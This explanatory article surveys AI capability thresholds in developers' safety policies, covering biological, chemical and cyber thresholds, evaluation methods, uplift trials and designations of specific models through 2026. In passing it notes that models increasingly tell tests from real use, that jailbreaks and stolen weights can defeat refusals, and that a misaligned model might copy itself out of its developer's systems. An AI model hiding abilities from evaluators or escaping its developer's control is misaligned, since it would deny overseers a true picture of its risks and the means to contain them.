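# Thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities and how society responds when they are crossed

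## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds new safeguards. Examples include being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in 2023, in voluntary safety policies that also set out how they will test their models and what protections they will have ready when a model reaches a threshold.

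The policies concern frontier models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the term for general-purpose systems (those that can each handle a wide variety of tasks) that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which newer models have long since overtaken. The frontier changes as models improve, while a capability threshold is, at least in principle, fixed. The most advanced model at a given time can fall below every threshold, and a few years later a cheap model well behind the frontier may cross one.

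### From a capability to a test to a safeguard

An if-then commitment ties a threshold to action. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y, and must hold back release or further training until those safeguards are in place. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, works through one case in detail.

Suppose a developer commits in advance to two precautions for any model that could, through conversation, give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. It will offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and it will store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Secure storage matters because anyone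 with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, even if the public version resists "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). A developer that cannot take both precautions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Ideally, an experiment would test whether a model can help novices build a biological or chemical weapon. One group of determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise would get basic equipment, the internet and the model, while a control group would get everything except the model. The difference in how often the two groups succeeded would be the model's uplift. Nobody can run that experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment primer describes more practical substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can have a human expert play a future model over chat, learn where people get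 stuck, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The simplest method is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was also the most common when the primer appeared.

All of these are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do. The quizzes are far easier than the dangerous tasks that people worry about, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to be much of a substitute for a weapons expert, but one that does well may or may not be. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported roughly this problem. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

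Testers can also underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model may look incapable only because nobody prompted it well or gave it the right tools, so serious evaluators assign experienced people to "elicitation", the work of getting the best performance out of a model. It may look capable because it memorised similar problems during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer problem, which is that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and acts when tests put a model near the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

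The scheme appeals partly because people can agree to it even if they disagree about when, or whether, AI will develop the dangerous capability. Those who expect it next year expect safeguards then too, while those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than the tests.

### The exact definition, and its neighbours

The major companies define capability thresholds in similar ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines one as a concrete description of what a system might help someone do, or do on its own, that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set them, the company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies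 the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. If the company has thought of the right paths, a model below the level can't cause the harm, but a model above it won't necessarily do so.

Definitions of "capability threshold" vary somewhat. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of both capabilities and adequate safeguards, but acknowledges in a note that others mean capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response to a crossing. The narrower meaning is clearer, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it in their definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has broadened the term in a different way. Its table now lists each "capability or usage threshold" because one entry depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and how much sensitive material it can access. A model could therefore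 cross that threshold through heavier reliance or greater access, without any change in its capabilities.

A compute threshold instead measures the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, in floating-point operations. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶. The advantage is that a developer can forecast the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation techniques and new architectures among the ways to raise capability without more compute. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a stated training cost under $6 million and reported scores above GPT-4o's on several benchmarks. Koessler and colleagues would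 use compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide whether a model may be released.

A capability threshold is a stand-in for a risk threshold, which limits the probability and size of harm directly. Risk thresholds are the older idea and are common in industries where accidents can kill people. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Capability is an imperfect substitute for risk because risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

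Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would stop a company from guarding strictly against a small danger in biology while tolerating a larger one in hacking, and a limit fixed beforehand leaves less room to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then making release decisions mainly by the capability thresholds.

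A developer whose AI crosses a capability threshold may continue if it adds safeguards, but past a red line it may not continue, whatever safeguards it has. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a list of red lines. For instance, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The company policies treat much the same ability to assist with weapons as a capability threshold. The disagreement is over whether any safeguards could make that ability tolerable.

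Early-warning levels sit below a threshold to protect the buffer. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should go off when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When one goes off, the company must examine the model more closely. If it concludes that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, it may move the alert threshold. Its "Tracked Capability Levels", new in 2026, are separate, lower capability thresholds for harms that are significant but less than severe. Pistillo would replace capability thresholds altogether with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a dangerous ability requires. One reason is that outsiders can reasonably disagree about whether a model has met wording as loose as "meaningfully improved assistance".

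An incident is something that has happened, such as a break-in or a leak. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, separately, preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. Either could have occurred without the other, because a weak model can be involved in an incident, and a model can cross a threshold in a laboratory without harming anyone.

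### Three hard cases

A model with the dangerous ability has crossed the threshold even if refusals, filters and monitoring stop nearly everyone from using that ability. The definitions concern what a model could do without safeguards, and someone who stole the weights could still use the ability. OpenAI's first framework blurred this distinction because it graded models after mitigation and allowed release at "medium" or below, so good safeguards could lower a model's grade. The 2025 version uses the model's ability to determine whether it has crossed a threshold, and makes its release depend on the safeguards.

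The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) turns that separation into a general scheme. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which mark abilities that could enable extreme harm if a company added no further safeguards, from "acceptable development or deployment thresholds", which determine whether a company may release a model with safeguards or train it further. When a model crosses an enabling threshold, the company assesses its risks more closely and strengthens protections. It then judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable, given the model's abilities, the likely effectiveness of the safeguards and the resilience of society. Most public argument about crossings concerns the enabling threshold. The acceptability judgement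 is much closer to a risk threshold, and it is vaguer, since companies ask whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" or "appropriately mitigate" the danger.

A weaker model, just short of the threshold, could easily add more risk than the stronger, guarded model if its developer publishes the weights with no safeguards. Yet under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels counts as acceptable to deploy. Thousands of people may use the weaker model unmonitored, and some will improve it with further training and better tools. The ability that matters is what the model can do after those improvements, so a capability threshold works badly here unless the tester allows for them. A risk threshold would account for the added risk if anyone could calculate one. Meta's framework partly addresses the problem by rating a model for the setting in which the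 company plans to release it, whether closed, limited or with open weights.

Company policies differ most on whether a model crosses a threshold when a rival has already released the same capability. The answer depends on the baseline against which a policy measures uplift. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic also used a fixed baseline, of 2023, for its initial assessments. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release makes no difference, so the second model to acquire the capability crosses the threshold just as the first did. Microsoft instead compares a model with whatever is currently available, including open-weight models, and Meta asks whether an outcome is "net new" given other frontier models. Under these two policies, a model may not cross the threshold if another company has already released the same capability.

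The Frontier Model Forum describes the drawbacks of each approach. A fixed baseline may put a careful company at a disadvantage while careless ones carry on. A moving baseline permits "risk creep", in which successive releases each add too little to what is already available to count, but together produce a tool that nobody would have approved in one step. Even the companies with fixed baselines left themselves room to relax their safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has verifiably released a similar system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI confirms this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. A competitor's release can therefore reduce the safeguards required after a threshold is crossed, even though the threshold still counts as crossed.

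### How the frameworks spread

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September of that year. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since said that it hoped other developers would copy the policy and that crossing a threshold might prompt them and governments to act.

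Other companies soon copied the approach. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. Google DeepMind's policy was the third. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates it to 17 May 2024 and lists its domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The policy named dangerous levels and possible safeguards but, unlike the other two policies, did not yet say which safeguards went with which level.

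The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. The companies could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a model is used, so they did not commit to capability thresholds in particular. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

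| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluation | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluation | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Updates to the policy | 12 |

The elements found in every policy are those that commit a company to the least. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have policies without capability thresholds. Magic and xAI have thresholds but don't commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities when testing it, and METR notes that both rely heavily on benchmark scores. This combination is weak because a model can score below a threshold that it would cross with fuller elicitation. METR's comparison is also partly out of date, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both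 replaced the versions it covered.

### How far experts agree

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They came from government, business, academia and civil society.

On average, respondents agreed that there should be capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), and were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28). They agreed more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). Support for capability thresholds was strongest where they trigger extra safeguards (1.21). It was much weaker where they decide whether to pause development (0.50), and that statement was among those that divided respondents most. Of all 98 statements, respondents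 disagreed most with the one saying that AI companies alone should set the thresholds (−1.43), which is how nearly every existing capability threshold was set.

Private-sector respondents only weakly supported notifying an independent public body when a threshold is crossed (an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else), and they leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42, compared with 0.52). These averages should be read with some caution because Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and they concede that their questions may have implied this. Even so, respondents agreed that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and assess (1.21), that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), and that for many risks there is no shared account of how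 a model would lead to the harm (1.06).

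## Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a capability threshold for models that could help people of modest skill or means cause mass harm with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, which mainly concerns new kinds of weapon. In 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having crossed the lower threshold. It judged that they had not crossed the higher one, but was less sure of this than it had been about earlier models.

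### The wording now in force

The table paraphrases Anthropic's wording from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from April 2026. OpenAI's wording is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
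| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | Not stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
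| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or leave the model to produce a biological threat by itself | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Carry out one of the company's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Severe |
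| Google DeepMind, tracked level | The same | The same | The same | Significant but not severe |

The "novices" have some technical background. OpenAI requires only a basic one in a relevant field, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example. In May 2025 Microsoft called people with that kind of education "medium-skilled" and had a higher risk level for models that greatly help low-skilled people. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources, so its equivalent group could include a trained biologist with little money.

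The tasks differ too. OpenAI's High level requires only that the model help someone create a threat, while Anthropic's lower threshold also includes deploying it. Read literally, a model that could help with production but not deployment could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical level can also apply to a model acting on its own. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention, it would be Critical even if the agent it produced was already known.

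Because the baselines differ, some advice that the best chatbots of 2023 could already give would count as uplift under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not under Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic's current wording for non-novel weapons has no baseline. The version in force in May 2025 used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise to begin with.

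Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold applies only to weapons whose consequences could match those of COVID-19. It explicitly covers chemical weapons, but few of them could plausibly meet that standard. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it also uses the results as its indicator for chemical capabilities.

None of the companies says how much help a model must give to cross the threshold. They write "significantly" or "meaningful", which someone has to interpret when the test results come in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High level could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people with the right background had access to a model, even 0.01% would be a hundred people.

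### Why the first threshold concerns novices

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six member companies and found that each had a slightly different version of the same threshold, for models that significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Several companies also had thresholds for help to experts, but the Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people.

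The main reason for starting with novices is that they lack expertise, which is what a chatbot can most easily supply, by explaining specialist material and working out why an attempt failed. A virologist already has much of the relevant skill, and a government can hire virologists, but a small group that wants to kill people may have no such expertise. OpenAI accordingly describes the danger at its High level as more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents, and reserves the possibility of a new kind of threat for its Critical level.

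Novices are also easier to study, because researchers can recruit them in large numbers and measure how they perform. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns specialists, and there may be only hundreds of them in the world, too few for a large trial.

But besides expertise, an attacker needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, which information alone may not provide. The Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs closer assessment or stronger safeguards. It adds that help to trained people may also be worth monitoring. For instance, a model could make a biologist's gene-editing experiments more efficient, making it easier to create a highly dangerous new pathogen.

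### Knowledge tests, expert probing and trials

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather, and models do very well on them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. These tests consist of short problems on a screen, so they don't measure manual skill or the judgement that people usually learn from a mentor. Experts also write the questions in technical language, so a good score shows that a model can answer well-put questions, which a novice may not know how to ask.

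In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. This suits tasks with no answer key, such as coming up with a plausible idea for a weapon or recognising a bad one. Its weakness is that the result depends on which experts take part and how hard they try.

Uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model, come closest to measuring what the thresholds define, but they are slow and expensive. According to Hong and colleagues, participants in most earlier public studies only had to find information or write plans. The few studies that tested hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

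The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing separately for each of the main bottlenecks, including acquiring materials and designing the weapon, and then judging all the results together. It concedes that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of results would show that a model has crossed the threshold.

### How a trial can leave the question open

Even a well-run trial may not show whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company decides that tripling novices' success rate would count as significant uplift. It recruits 100 novices and gives half of them access to the model. Two of the 50 without the model complete the task (4%), compared with four of the 50 with it (8%), so the model appears to have doubled the success rate.

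Six successes are very few to go on. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval around a ratio divides and multiplies it by exp(1.96 × s), where s depends on the counts:

s = √(1/4 − 1/50 + 1/2 − 1/50) ≈ 0.84

The interval runs from about 0.4 to 10.4, so the data are compatible with a model that cuts the success rate by more than half, one that makes no difference, and one that multiplies it by ten. The company can't claim to have shown either that the model helps or that it falls short of a threefold improvement.

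The terms 1/4 and 1/2 come from the numbers of successes, and they account for nearly all the uncertainty. If the company repeated the trial with 1,000 people in each group and got the same rates, there would be 80 successes with the model and 40 without. The interval would narrow to between about 1.4 and 2.9, which would show that the model raises the success rate, but by less than a factor of three. The tasks most relevant to weapons are hard, so successes are rare and a trial needs many people.

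### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, either to a control group of 76, who could use the internet but no AI, or to a group of 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

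The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

On that measure, people with AI did no better than people without it. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so this result alone is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

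The other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.

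Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 86% probability of some benefit, and a benefit much above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The pooled estimate is probably the most useful single estimate from the trial, but it is less secure than a planned result because the researchers added the analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main comparison.

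The researchers had expected many more people to finish the core tasks. Their plan assumed that 18.8% would do so without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

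The participants' experience helps explain why the models' high test scores did not carry over to the lab tasks. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and novices struggled to get accurate help with it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model or other resource. Over the weeks, people with AI rated its help lower, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. In growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, heavier use of AI didn't predict success.

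We cannot infer from the trial how much the models would help someone make a real weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials. They worked on separate tasks, some simplified, and never had to combine them into a full project. On the other hand, practised users might have got much more help from the same models, which are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

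The comparison is closest to Google DeepMind's baseline, because the control group had the internet but not generative AI. It doesn't test Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which concerns skilled, well-funded teams.

### The designations of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, which had not yet begun. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, and the news site gentic.news describes the decision as one made despite that uncertainty. Anthropic was therefore not claiming that Opus 4 could enable a science graduate to make a weapon.

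In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High threshold, and that the company said models would soon be capable of "novice uplift" unless it took precautions. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. This was also precautionary, as OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

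Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern at several companies, which released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had good reason to be cautious, but their caution does not prove that the models provide such help. Hong and colleagues' trial, published in February 2026, neither supplied that proof nor showed that the caution was unnecessary.

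Google DeepMind's early-warning notices mean less, since they show only that a model has reached an alert threshold. To decide whether a model has reached the critical level, the company has to estimate harm as well as ability, because the definition of that level refers to "additional expected harm". In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts to identify scenarios in which the model might give attackers meaningful uplift. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is little historical and empirical data. Even a perfect test of the model's abilities would not remove that uncertainty, but the company still considered the estimates useful for deciding which scenarios deserve most attention.

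### Anthropic and novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds CB-1, for non-novel weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. It assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. *CB Threat Models*, a companion page, reports that Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

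Saving experts time is only indirect evidence that a model crosses a threshold for helping people with basic training. This was still a problem with Mythos 5, a later and stronger model. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use that model to develop chemical or biological weapons. The company still treated it as having CB-1 capabilities.

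Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It adopted protections against both dangers, and released Fable 5, the public version, with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic explained the block by saying that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to a frontier model's raw capabilities could accelerate.

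A model can give well-resourced attackers significant uplift without crossing CB-2, the threshold that covers such attackers. To cross it, a model must be able to stand in for a scarce specialist, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could complete the whole project without recruiting one. A model that only halved the team's development time would not cross CB-2 if the team still needed the specialist.

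The threshold used to be broader. In May 2025 Anthropic's higher threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, for example by designing new weapons or substantially accelerating existing work. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds much like that older threshold. The new wording has an advantage, since whether a team still needs a particular kind of specialist is a more definite question than whether its uplift is "substantial". The drawback is that a model can become much more useful to a weapons programme without crossing any further threshold.

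Anthropic judged later models the same way. In July it treated Claude Opus 5, which was no more capable overall than Fable 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It then reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on that model's public counterpart, Fable 5.1.

MCNAIR published an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, which found that the CB-2 judgement rested mostly on red-teaming. In those exercises, the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical advice with the right degree of confidence. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for this threshold was a sequence-design task that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Relying on people makes sense because it is hard to test with a quiz whether a model can replace a leading specialist.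 But it also makes each assessment slow, and it makes the decision depend on weaknesses that the next model may not have.

gentic.news argues that because these abilities are hard to measure, assessments are biased towards finding that a model has not crossed the threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would shift the balance towards caution. Google DeepMind's tracked level is intermediate in a different sense, because it requires less harm. A warning level for novel weapons would have to describe a model that speeds up a skilled team but can't replace the member whose skills are rarest. Anthropic already describes Mythos 5 much like this.

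## Thresholds for cyberattack

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for hacking, and in September 2026 it announced that a model called Astra had crossed the higher one. Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold. Anthropic has none, although its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network in the British government's tests. The evidence is better here than in biology, mainly because testers can run attack code and see whether it works.

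### The wording of the thresholds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. Hardened targets have extra layers of defence, so an attacker often needs more than one flaw. A modern browser, for example, runs web pages in a sandbox, which limits the damage if a malicious page takes control. An end-to-end attack is the whole operation, from the first break-in to the attacker's goal.

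A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which presumably means those useful in a real attack. The model doesn't have to do anything a skilled hacker couldn't. OpenAI worries that attacks that no longer need scarce human skill could become common enough to overwhelm defenders.

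There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model with suitable tools qualifies if, with no person intervening, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and write working exploits for them, and can do so across many critical systems that are hardened and in actual use. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI fears that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

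OpenAI does not define "many" or "critical systems". Its plain-language summary of the threshold, in *Path to Astra* (2026), is looser than the formal text. It describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which could include a model that attacks non-critical systems or works with occasional human intervention.

Unlike OpenAI's biology threshold, which concerns help given to a "novice", the cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model does by itself. Testers can therefore give the model a target and observe the result, without recruiting people and comparing their success rates.

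Google DeepMind (2025) ties its cyber threshold to harm, as it does in biology. Under the definition adopted in September 2025, a model reaches the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A working exploit is therefore not enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the lower levels that the company tracks but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

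The threshold table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) has no separate row for cyberattack, and the company's August 2026 risk report leaves cyber out of its core threat models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the reason to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. He finds the omission odd and thinks a developer has to deal with the risk in practice.

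Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive if a cyberattack is compared with a pandemic. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which a cyberattack could plausibly cause without killing many people. Hacking skill also contributes to other dangers. Several scenarios in Anthropic's own analysis of misaligned models, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems, would probably require it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. But that would depend on the company's judgement at the time, and an if-then commitment is supposed to settle the response in advance.

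### Capture-the-flag tasks and the first High model

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag task. Testers build a small system with a weakness and hide a string of text, the "flag", where a model can read it only by exploiting the weakness. A computer can mark the answer. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

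In December OpenAI warned that it expected this trend to continue and said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the change to models' ability to work for long periods. He said the resulting brute-force attacks "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. As with ChatGPT Agent in biology, this did not mean OpenAI had found that the model crossed the threshold.

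Capture-the-flag tasks soon became too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the "practitioner" tasks and 71.4% of the "expert" ones. By September OpenAI had retired both tests it used to assess High capability, an internal capture-the-flag set and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because its models were scoring near the top. Making the tasks harder would also not remove one limitation, which is that each is guaranteed to contain a weakness and gives the model only a small system to search.

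AISI also measures progress by how long human experts need for the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February 2026 estimate, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, was 4.7 months. Over a year, the task length would multiply by about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

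### Simulated networks and Claude Mythos Preview

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI arranged its early ranges as chains of vulnerabilities, starting just after an attacker has gained access to the network. These ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

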